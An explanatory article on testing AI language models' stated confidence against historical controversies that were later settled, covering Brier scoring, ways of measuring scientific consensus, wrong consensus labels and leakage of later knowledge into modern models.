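# Testing AI models' confidence on historical controversies that have since been settled

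## What the test is and why people want it

Backtesting on settled controversies is a proposed way to find out how far people can trust an AI language model's stated confidence on questions nobody can yet answer. A tester picks a scientific, legal or moral question that informed people once disagreed about and later came to agree on. The model gets only information available before the agreement and states a probability for one of the answers. The tester compares that probability with the answer the field settled on, then repeats the exercise with many other questions. The word "backtest" comes from finance, where traders run a strategy on old market data to see how it would have done.

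Researchers have studied most parts of such a test, but as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the full test on a large set of past controversies.

People want this test because the usual way of checking a model's confidence requires known answers. One collects many claims made at 80% confidence and counts how many were true, which can't be done for open questions. Some evaluators instead assume how often a well-calibrated model should hedge. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated auditor that puts contested questions to a model, such as whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and counts the answers that contain no hedging words. The auditor then tests whether that share exceeds 33%, assuming that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of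 the time. The 67% is a stipulation, and a model that put "some researchers believe" in front of every answer would pass, even on questions where the evidence leans heavily one way.

Other evaluators wait for the answers. In mathematics the wait can now be short, because AI systems solve some of the open problems themselves. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a study in which a model estimated its probability of solving each of 100 conjectures. Models from the same family then tried to solve them using search, computation and parallel copies, and solved nine of the 92 that were still open when the model gave its estimates. These results test the model's confidence in its own abilities, but any view it has on whether the remaining conjectures are true can't be graded until they are settled.

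Outside mathematics, the wait for an answer is usually longer. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, froze 200 computer-generated research questions in August 2026 and cannot score them until 2031. Many moral and historical disputes have no set date by which they will be resolved. Past controversies are attractive because they have already been settled, so models can be scored on them immediately.

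### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 statistics paper by A. P. Dawid, gives the classic definition. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they assign a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability.

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, says each time that it is 80% sure, and gets six right. A calibrated model would get about eight right, so this one looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. But ten answers are too few to be sure, because a calibrated model would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance. With sixty right out of a hundred, the chance of a calibrated model doing that badly falls below one in 100,000, provided the questions are independent.

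The usual single number for grading such forecasts goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared errors. In the form most people use today, the Brier score is

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the thing happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Brier's own version adds up the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its figures are twice as large.

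For the ten answers above, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each right answer and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones add up to 2.80, an average of 0.28. If the model had given 60% confidence each time, its average penalty would have been 0.24. At 50%, which amounts to declining to answer, it would have been 0.25, so the model scored worse than if it had declined every question, even though most of its answers were right.

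The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe, which matters for any test a developer might want to win. If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. Brier wanted this property because he had seen weather forecasters hedge or play the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. Reporting the real chance gives the best average score, but not necessarily the best chance of ranking first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a gamble with even odds of excellent results or complete failure is much more likely to top a leaderboard than a calibrated strategy.

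Good calibration alone also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the modern form of the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecaster in the example, who distinguished some wet days from dry ones, scored 0.095.

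Statisticians capture the difference by splitting the Brier score in two. They group the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. The refinement part is the average of f(1 − f), where f is the event's frequency in the group. It is small when the groups separate events that happen from events that do not. In the example of six right out of ten, calibration contributes (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and refinement contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to the Brier score of 0.28.

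A tester can phrase any dispute so that the winning side is "yes" or so that it is "no", and a careful tester would do each half of the time. A model that answers 50% to every question is then perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but its answers don't distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones. A useful result needs both parts of the score: stated probabilities that closely match how often the answer is "yes", and probabilities that move away from 50% when the evidence available at the time justified it.

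### The procedure and what it takes for granted

Continental drift, the claim that the continents have moved thousands of miles across the Earth's surface, can serve as the example for every step. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, most geologists rejected it for decades, and the field accepted it in the 1960s with the theory of plate tectonics.

1. The tester chooses a question and an as-of date, after which no information may inform the answer. For continental drift the date might be 1940. The question has to be contested on that date and settled now, so the tester has to be able to recognise both conditions. The choice must also give nothing away, and that is harder than it sounds. A theory most experts rejected in 1940 is likelier to turn up in a test today if it won. Clues of this kind, which come from the fact that somebody chose the question and can grade it, go by the name of logical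 leakage.

2. The tester withholds everything later than the as-of date. One can tell a modern model to reason as if it were 1940, or use a vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date (*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930). Either way the tester assumes that no later information gets through in training, retrieval or fine-tuning. Where some does, the test suffers from temporal leakage, and a high score may be memory.

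3. The tester asks for a probability and fixes it, together with the exact wording of the question, before comparing anything with later events. Mao's protocol for a related test has the same rule, because otherwise the wording drifts toward what the evaluator has since learned. This step assumes that the number a model states is a fair reading of its confidence, and that a slightly different prompt would not have produced a very different number.

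4. The tester scores the probability against the later consensus. The consensus serves as a proxy ground truth, an answer used in place of the truth, and the scoring is only as good as the consensus is correct. Geologists today have satellite measurements of moving plates. Ethics has nothing similar, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, writes that points of agreement there feel much less like "ground truth".

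5. The tester repeats all this over many questions. One answer says almost nothing about calibration, for the reason the ten-question example gives. The statistics assume that the questions are a fair sample of controversies and that each adds information of its own, which Carl Shulman, whose proposal comes up below, doubts for large events that share one history.

6. The tester draws a conclusion about questions still open. If the model's 70% meant 70% on old disputes, perhaps it means 70% on current ones. This assumes that open questions resemble the ones that closed, in the respects that affect the model's confidence. Careful work on the earlier steps cannot secure this one, since the open questions supply no answers to check it with.

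Mao's study is the closest to the full procedure, and it shows one way scoring can go wrong. Its main instance has a cutoff at the end of 2020, a collection of 2,512 earlier astronomy papers from which systems generate research questions, and 1,891 later papers that show what became of those questions. The study doesn't use probabilities. A judge decides whether later science answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it again independently or ignored it, and whether the premise held up. Two people working independently on 90 such items agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Mao concludes that the outcome categories themselves fail validation. A test on famous controversies would use starker outcomes than "partly addressed", so its graders should agree more often. But someone would still have to judge what the field concluded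 in each case, and a test-builder would want to measure how well two people agree on those judgments before scoring any model.

Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose a similar test for people in *Predicting the Past*. They want historians to make "retrodictions", which are explicit predictions, with confidence levels, about what closed archives will show once they open. They suggest tournaments in which the organisers hold newly released documents and participants who have not seen them predict the contents. These would follow the forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 expert forecasts about world events. Retrodictions are easier to score than answers about controversies, because one can check whether a released file contains a particular order, for example. But both tests share the difficulty of generalising from some historical cases to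 others. Some critics say that lessons from one case never carry over to another. Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows, and that the way to find out is to test enough cases.

### Two statements of the idea

In his short talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans says that a base language model learns to imitate text, which is a different skill from saying true things. Anyone who wants an AI that makes beliefs more accurate and better calibrated therefore needs "gold standard" examples of good performance, both to train the system and to evaluate it. Evans names three sources for these examples: human judges, who already rate models' answers for companies; algorithms, which can grade answers where fixed rules decide the result, as in a board game; and historical data.

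Contested questions are hard to score with human ratings or algorithms. Human judges disagree about these questions, so their ratings would mostly teach the model which side the judges were on, and no algorithm computes whether a legal doctrine is sound. History can still be used because it contains cases where somebody reasoned under uncertainty and the answer became known later. Evans gives the example of a model trained on text up to 2019 and scored on its forecasts of events up to 2024. Evans is particularly interested in the first year of the pandemic, since the situation was new and human forecasters often got the next six months wrong. Testing a model on controversies follows the same argument but scores it against a change in expert opinion, which is less definite than an event.

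Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, starts instead with questions that have no feedback. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host asked how AI could help with philosophy when nobody can check the answers. Shulman proposed grading the rules of reasoning. Some can be written down, such as pre-registering a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether one would accept an argument if the political sides were reversed. Researchers can have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions with knowable answers and see which sets do best. Shulman wants the winning set to be small and simple, because a long enough list of rules could have the answers built into it. The set should also work when a system that is trying to deceive has to follow it.

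Shulman cites Registered Reports as evidence that a rule can make a large difference. In this format, a journal commits to publishing a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Shulman says these studies replicate about as well as they should, while perhaps half of studies in prestigious journals replicate.

Before anyone extends the rules to philosophy, Shulman would test them on hard cases where the evidence at the time was thin. One such test is whether a reasoner with all the data of 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. Success would show that the rules work without overwhelming evidence, which philosophy always lacks. Shulman expects the extended rules to do better than people's present methods, "probably quite dramatically so". According to the interview, calibration also matters because the most reasonable view on many disputed questions may be something like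 70%, while people with an interest in the matter act as if it were 100% or zero. A source that gave well-calibrated probabilities on such questions would be useful.

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research group Forethought that acknowledges a large debt to Shulman, calls the exercise "past-casting". It describes how competent models that had seen nothing from the last 3, 30 or possibly 300 years could help researchers learn what kinds of reasoning do well over long periods. The essay recommends looking for lessons people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because a 100,000-word prompt that happens to score well would be hard to apply sensibly to a new kind of question.

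Good reasoning about checkable questions may be a different skill from good reasoning about uncheckable ones. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises this worry about what the post calls "the Carl plan" in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. Success in science might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. An exchange in the comments on Forethought's newsletter arrived at a partial remedy, which is to also test the systems on questions in unverifiable fields where people are already confident of the answer. Settled moral and legal controversies are an obvious source of such questions. A critic in the same exchange was not satisfied and asked what method decides which answers count as "right".

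### Accuracy, calibration and discovery

A backtest can measure several abilities, and people who discuss it do not always specify which they mean. Accuracy is how often the model picks the side that won, and calibration is whether its stated confidence matches that frequency. Good accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *SciPredict*, a benchmark on which models predict the results of scientific experiments, found that frontier models were about as accurate as human experts but very poor at recognizing which of their predictions were reliable. For open questions, people need calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time is useful if it states 60% confidence, but if it states 90%, it can dangerously mislead people into relying on it too much.

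A test of discovery differs from a calibration test because the model has to produce the idea itself. Evans imagines training a model on text up to 1989 and seeing whether it can reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. In a calibration test, the question supplies the idea. Anyone who asks a model trained on text up to 1900 how likely it is that atoms absorb energy only in fixed amounts has already done much of the discovering. Shulman's quantum mechanics example could be either kind of test, depending on how the question is worded. A model might therefore be well calibrated on old disputes but never originate anything, or it might produce brilliant conjectures without being able to tell which of them to believe.

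The same tools can also measure how faithfully a model represents a period, which nearly reverses the scoring. *Chronologic* (2026) uses Brier scores, among other methods, to test how well models represent the past, with questions such as what a liberal British politician of the early 1840s might say about the "necessaries of life". The right answer is what people of the time would have said, including their mistakes. A model that rejected continental drift as firmly as most geologists did in 1940 would represent the period faithfully but score very badly in a calibration backtest.

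## When a question counts as settled, and whether consensus can stand in for truth

A scientific consensus is agreement strong enough that the people who work on a question stop treating it as open, though the accepted answer can still be false. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* defines a fact as a claim the relevant community accepts, whether or not it matches reality. A tester who grades models on old controversies has to know which side the community accepted, and when, because the as-of date must come before the agreement. Researchers have measured agreement by surveying scientists, reading textbooks, mapping citations and, most recently, having language models read the literature. These methods can give settlement dates that are years apart, and sometimes they give different answers.

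### Ways of measuring agreement

Surveys are the most direct way to measure consensus. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries in June 2023 how far they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, which seems low for a claim with so little serious opposition. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% did. Six months later the team asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, leaving out "beyond reasonable doubt", and agreement rose above 99%. Only 143 of the 577 people they emailed replied, so the two groups may differ, but the new wording probably explains much of the increase.

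The same answers can also give different scores, depending on how they are counted. Suppose that out of 100 scientists, 60 strongly agree, 20 agree, 12 are neutral, 5 disagree and 3 strongly disagree. The plain agreement rate is 80%. Leaving out the neutral answers makes it 91%, counting each "strongly" answer twice makes it 86%, and doing both makes it 93%. Vickers and colleagues see no single correct method, and recommend comparing each new survey with a baseline survey scored the same way.

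Some researchers use an index of how tightly the answers cluster. The one in *Scientists have favorable opinions on immunity certificates* is

C = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer xᵢ, μ is the average answer and d is the distance between the two ends of the scale. C is 0 when people split evenly between the extremes and 1 when they all give the same answer. It would also be 1 if everybody ticked "neutral", so a high value doesn't by itself mean that a community has accepted anything.

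Few old controversies have surveys from the right years, so a tester will often have to rely on documents, such as textbooks. According to *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science*, textbooks consist almost entirely of settled science and leave out the signals of doubt found in research papers. A tester could therefore date a settlement by the first editions that present a claim without rivals. But new editions come out years apart, and because textbooks leave out doubt, a claim with 80% support can look the same as one with 99%.

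Citations give a finer record, and the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman introduced a way to use them in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). The analyst collects the papers on a question, links each one to the papers it cites, and divides the network into groups of papers that mostly cite each other. Modularity measures how sharply the network divides. It is roughly the share of citations that stay inside a group, minus the share expected if papers cited each other at random. Scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, so rival camps produce high modularity. The analyst repeats the calculation over a moving window of years, adjusting for the growing number of papers. If modularity falls and stays low, Shwed and Bearman conclude that the field has reached consensus.

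When a question appears settled depends partly on which papers are analyzed. In 2013, during a US Supreme Court hearing on same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) checked this with 19,430 publications. Modularity, which measures how far papers split into groups that mainly cite each other, was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. The researchers repeated the analysis on smaller sets of papers, built around the works cited in the court briefs and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. The closer they kept to those core works, the later consensus seemed to arrive, although every version showed it from the late 1990s on. Because modularity can't show which view won, adams and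 Light also read the most-cited tenth of the papers from several periods. The later ones overwhelmingly reported no differences between these children and others.

A citation network can also look united because its members ignore dissenters. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examines the literature on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies and the colorectal cancer studies they cited, researchers who believed in the operation cited one another heavily. An article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations.

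Other critics of Shwed and Bearman's method said it had little value unless it separated approving citations from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that this would require expert judgment, which they had designed the method to avoid. That defence is weaker for a backtest, because somebody has to read the papers anyway to learn which side won.

Language models can now do some of that reading. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used them to read papers on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. From 179,538 papers published between 1950 and 2025, the team kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A model then scored each remaining paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine proposed mechanisms, and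 5,446 papers supported at least one.

The resulting consensus depended on both the material and the date. Each family of superconductors had its own mix of favoured mechanisms. Electron–phonon coupling, in which crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs, dominated until researchers discovered copper-based superconductors, called cuprates, in the 1980s. Support then split among several mechanisms.

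The results changed again when Cheng and colleagues multiplied each score by the paper's citation count and by a factor that favours newer techniques, e^(−0.05 × age in years), averaged over the techniques in the paper. A 20-year-old technique gets 37% of the weight of a new one, and a 50-year-old technique gets 8%. With these weights, support for electron–phonon coupling fell even for superconductors made of a single element, where it is the textbook explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations. The fall could also be an artefact, because a formula that discounts old techniques will discount the experiments that settled old questions. A tester who used such weights might count questions as open when physicists consider them settled.

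Official statements are another possible marker, but their timing doesn't match the citation record well. According to adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came out before the citation network had settled, while the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel came well after. The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* reports Shwed and Bearman's findings that scientists had initially settled the human role in climate change by the early 1990s, but that the smoking literature went back and forth for decades. The article blames that delay on publishable but biased studies paid for by the tobacco industry. If the as-of date fell shortly after the Surgeon General's report, a tester relying on official statements would drop the smoking question as already settled, while one relying on citations would keep it.

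It seems safest to use only questions that count as settled by several measures, and to set the as-of date well before the earliest settlement date among those measures. That would leave fewer questions, and many old disputes may have only one available measure.

### Controversies that ended without a winner

A dispute can stop without anyone having answered the question. Shwed and Bearman call a literature spiral when researchers answer a question and move on to harder ones, cyclical when they keep returning to the same question, and flat when they have no real dispute and are only responding to outside critics. Boston University School of Public Health's *How Do We Know When We Know Something?* (2017) gives the health effects of salt as a cyclical case, in which researchers were 50% more likely to cite papers that shared their position. It gives vaccine safety as a flat case. Public arguments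 like the one over vaccine safety don't belong in a backtest, because informed people never disagreed much.

Some questions end because researchers abandon an assumption behind them. Nineteenth-century physicists argued about whether the Earth dragged the ether, the supposed medium of light, along with it. After relativity, physicists no longer believed in an ether that could be dragged. Other questions are settled only in part. Electron–phonon coupling explains superconductivity in many simple metals, but physicists still argue about the cuprates. Researchers may also lose interest in a question. Cheng and colleagues found that spin-liquid theories of superconductivity had faded in recent decades, but warn that thin support in the literature doesn't make a mechanism wrong.

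Some controversies end when the question turns out to make no sense, and a tester who marked such a question "yes" or "no" would be inventing an answer. Leaving these questions out can also distort the scores, because nobody knew at the as-of date which questions would get an answer. Suppose a forecaster gave 50% to theory A, 20% to theory B and 30% to the possibility that the question made no sense. If the test includes only answered questions, the forecaster's effective confidence in A is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, so scoring the original 50% would make the forecaster look underconfident. The simplest remedy is to keep the questions that made no sense and offer "neither" as an answer.

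Careful wording also helps. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers, the philosopher who led the COVID-19 survey, recommends narrow statements that can survive changes in the details. "Smoking causes cancer" remains true even if scientists revise their account of how it does so. In a backtest, however, the tester already knows which narrow statements survived and may choose the wording accordingly.

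### Being right and being agreed with

A careful forecaster may give very different probabilities to a claim being true and to experts agreeing on it by a certain date. Suppose a forecaster in 1955 is 85% sure that smoking causes lung cancer but expects tobacco companies to prolong the dispute, and so sees only a 50% chance that the field will agree on either side by 1965. If the field does agree, the forecaster expects it to pick the true side nine times out of ten.

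The chance that experts agree by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer is then 0.5 × (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), or 39%. If the question specifies that the field will reach agreement, the probability doubles to 78%. So a forecaster with the same beliefs can honestly answer 85%, 39% or 78%, depending on the question.

A backtest would score all three probabilities against the same later consensus. If the field agrees that smoking causes lung cancer, the Brier penalties are about 0.02 for 85%, 0.37 for 39% and 0.05 for 78%. A model that read "is it true?" as "will people accept it soon?" would score poorly even if its reasoning was sound, so the prompt has to make clear which question the tester means.

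The question wording that best matches the scoring is "If experts come to agree, which side will they take?" But people who ask a model about an open question usually want to know what is true. A model could become very good at predicting what scientists will come to believe, partly by tracking prestige and funding, and that skill would help less on questions where the more prestigious side is wrong.

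### The case for using consensus anyway

The argument for scoring against consensus goes roughly as follows.

1. The tester can find out what the community came to agree on.
2. By then the community had more evidence than anyone had at the as-of date, and it changed its mind in response to that evidence.
3. So the consensus is right much more often than it is wrong.
4. When the consensus is wrong, its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's mistakes.
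5. So scoring a model against the consensus gives nearly the same result as scoring it against the truth.

The measurement difficulties all concern the first premise. Simulations give some support to the second premise. In the models that *Misinformation Groupthink* (2019) discusses, scientists choose between two theories, gather evidence about the one they favour and share it with their peers. If one of them tries a new theory and it works better, the evidence can spread until everyone has switched. The simulations commonly end with everyone agreeing on the better theory, but not always.

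Vickers (2022) gives the boldest defence of the third premise in *What is future-proof science?*, arguing that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact and their community is large, international and diverse. According to Vickers, no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned. In an article for general readers, Vickers calls them the "best proxy we can ever have" for examining all the evidence oneself.

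The 95% threshold is hard to apply literally. The survey that Vickers led found 93% agreement that a virus causes COVID-19, which falls short of the threshold, although the survey team would treat that figure as the mark of a solid consensus. The diversity condition also affects which cases count. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed on claims that later turned out false, but Vickers excludes them because they were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. Vickers says the bar can be set this high because the criteria only have to be sufficient for a claim to last. But that makes the perfect record less impressive, because a critic can't easily tell whether diversity prevented mistakes or the condition just excluded the cases where consensus was wrong.

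### Abandoned theories

The best-known attack on the third premise is the pessimistic induction, which argues that since past scientists were so often wrong about successful theories, present scientists may be too. It is usually traced to the philosopher Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. Laudan responded by listing once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned. He claimed that for every successful past theory we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen that we think do not. Standard examples are phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat.

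Selective realists reply that scientists rarely abandon everything in a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, a central question in the debate is whether theories are abandoned as a whole or some parts tend to survive. Physicists gave up caloric but kept much of what its supporters had worked out about how heat moves. Such partial survival helps a backtest that asks about narrow claims.

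Critics answer that people identify the parts of a theory that deserved belief only after seeing which ones survived. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* concedes that in many cases a theory's success does little to show which of its claims will last. This is also a problem for testers, who have to decide now which parts of the current consensus to trust.

Other critics object to Laudan's sample. Hand-picked examples can show that successful theories sometimes fail, but not how often, and studies of large digitised journal collections have found evidence against the view that the history of science is full of abandoned theories. Many of the standard examples are also very old. Laudan's argument also relies on present-day science to identify the failures. For example, chemists say there is no phlogiston because they trust modern chemistry.

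McAllister (1993), in *Scientific Realism and the Criteria for Theory-Choice*, argues that realism is consistent with past scientists having thought highly of theories like phlogiston. That may defend realism, but a tester still needs to know how many of the test's answers are wrong.

### Pressure and reversal

Governments can also produce a consensus by force. *How Common Are Science Failures?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes how the Soviet government promoted Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity for political reasons. In 1948 the authorities declared genetics a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Geneticists lost their jobs, the state arrested some of them, and research stopped for about twenty years. A backtest that took its answers from the Soviet consensus of 1950 would have marked models wrong for saying that genes exist.

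An international community offers some protection, because geneticists elsewhere continued their work. A tester could also require that people were able to disagree without losing their jobs. But milder pressure is harder to detect, and the smoking case shows that money can prolong a dispute as well as end one.

Fields sometimes change their minds without any such pressure. Palaeontologists once thought dinosaurs were cold-blooded, and Robert Bakker helped to overturn that view. According to Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), a Yale professor who already held the minority view taught it to Bakker, and within seven years of Bakker's first paper *Scientific American* was writing of a "dinosaur renaissance". In this case, a survey that counted dissenters would have given some warning of the change.

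A reversed consensus harms the scoring less than one might expect, because the tester scores answers against today's consensus, not the earlier one. But it complicates the dating, because experts considered the question settled for a time before they reversed themselves, and a model asked during that period has to disagree with nearly everyone to be right. A field that has reversed itself once might also do so again.

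In the post, Alexander also tries to estimate how often whole fields go badly wrong, guessing that about 50 major fields each had room for about five major theories in the past century, which makes 250 chances to fail. Alexander counts Lysenkoism, Freudian psychoanalysis and behaviourism as failures, for a rate of 1.2%, and raises this to 3.6% to allow for failures nobody has noticed yet.

These numbers are very rough. The 250 is a guess, and the count leaves out cases where the right theory wasn't known yet. A commenter pointed out that two of the three failures come from a field Alexander knows well, and that the third is famous partly because an enemy state was responsible. Someone who knew geology or economics as well might find more failures. Formerly contested questions may also have a higher error rate than major theories in general, since competent people once supported both sides.

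### What wrong answers do to the score

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives its preferred answers a probability p, and the consensus is wrong at a rate e, independently of whether the model is right. The model matches the consensus when both are right or, on a yes-or-no question, when both are wrong. The share of its answers that the tester marks correct is therefore

s = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

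For p = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. The model's confidence was 90% and it was right 90% of the time, but the test measures its accuracy as 86%, so it looks overconfident by four points.

The formula is equivalent to s − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), so wrong labels pull every result towards 50% by the same proportion, and the most confident answers move furthest.

| Stated confidence | Marked correct if 1.2% of labels are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
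|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.8% | 59% | 58% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 68% | 66% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 86% | 82% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 94.1% | 89.2% |

Errors in the consensus answers hardly matter in a small test. With 100 answers at 90% confidence, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, nearly as much as a 5% error rate in the consensus answers would. With a thousand answers, the gap between confidence and measured accuracy caused by those errors would be clear, and a tester could easily mistake it for a fault in the model.

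A tester who knew the share of wrong labels, e, could convert the measured accuracy, s, into the true accuracy, p, using p = (s − e)/(1 − 2e). A measured accuracy of 86% means a true accuracy of 90% if 5% of the labels are wrong, but about 87% if only 1.2% are. A model that stated 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated in the first case and about three points overconfident in the second. Nobody knows the error rate well enough to tell which case applies.

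Wrong labels also weaken the Brier score's incentive for honesty. A calibrated model that says 90% gets an expected penalty of 0.09 when all the labels are right. If 5% are wrong, the penalty rises to 0.122, and the model could lower it slightly by saying 86%. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test would teach it to predict what experts agree on instead of what is true.

All of this assumes that the mistakes are independent, as the fourth premise requires. If the model and the consensus make the same mistakes, the test errs in the other direction and hides overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, of which only 80 are true, and the consensus is wrong on ten of the 100 questions. If the mistakes are independent, the tester would mark about 74 answers correct (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the model would look more overconfident than it is.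 But if the consensus makes all ten of its mistakes on questions where the model makes the same mistake, the tester would mark 90 answers correct, and the model would look calibrated when it is overconfident by ten points.

Shared mistakes are quite likely, because language models learn from what experts write. A model trained on the lung surgery papers would learn from many authors who believed in the operation and very few who doubted it. A tester who took the consensus from the same citations would mark the model's confidence as justified, whether or not the operation works. Even a model trained only on old text could share a mistake that experts made before its training cutoff and still make.

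Revealing a shared mistake takes evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the satellite measurements that show continents moving. Adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal it, and neither will asking more experts who learned from the same literature. A tester could report separate scores for questions that have such evidence and questions that rest only on expert agreement. The second group would include nearly all moral questions, where philosophers disagree about whether consensus reflects any truth. If a model looked well calibrated only in that group, shared mistakes would be one of the first explanations to suspect.

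## Keeping the later answer away from a modern model

Current language models train on text that includes the outcome of almost every famous controversy, usually many times. A tester can ask such a model for the probability, as of 1940, that the continents have moved. The request changes how the model phrases its answer, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from decades of textbooks that treat plate tectonics as fact.

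A model can learn later information even if the test question never appears in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that later events decide how a question turns out and also shape what people write afterwards, so a model trained on that writing picks up the answer. Much of the writing also lacks a clear date, as *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) points out, so a model has no dependable way to separate what people knew in 1940 from what they learned in 1965.

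Testers who use a modern model have tried telling it to ignore what came later, limiting what it can look up, and checking its reasoning for anything too recent.

### Telling the model to forget

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge works fairly well when the question is directly about that knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models by telling them to answer as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on facts that had since changed, such as who is president of the United States. They moved towards the older meaning about 70% of the time on words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok".

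When the later knowledge affected the answer only indirectly, the success rate fell to about 19%. One question was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place, with a cutoff of 2018. Anyone in 2018 would have said 2020, but a model that draws on information about the pandemic outputs 2021. A controversy backtest requires the model to ignore both the verdict and everything the verdict changed, such as which pieces of old evidence now look decisive.

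Better prompts help to some extent. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, whether each of 900 events from the 13th to the 21st century had ever happened. They set a simulated knowledge cutoff zero to nine years before each event, so the right answer was always "no". A plain instruction to respect the cutoff succeeded 72% of the time on average. The best prompt, which made the model restate the cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date, succeeded about 90% of the time. Most of these events are more than a century old, so a long gap between an event and the model's training cutoff doesn't solve the problem.

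A backtest needs probabilities from the model, and these can reflect later knowledge even when its wording does not. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest had resolved after every cutoff. Without special instructions, the models scored far better on the older questions, whose outcomes they could have memorised. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. Human forecasters had found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty explains little of the remaining gap.

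The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events are harder to suppress, which would be a problem for a test built on famous disputes.

They also checked the models' written reasoning for references to later events. Models trained to reason at length had the highest share of text free of such references (98.8%), but the gap between their scores on older and newer questions was larger than other models' (0.097 against 0.067). A tester can't establish from a model's explanation that it ignored the later answer.

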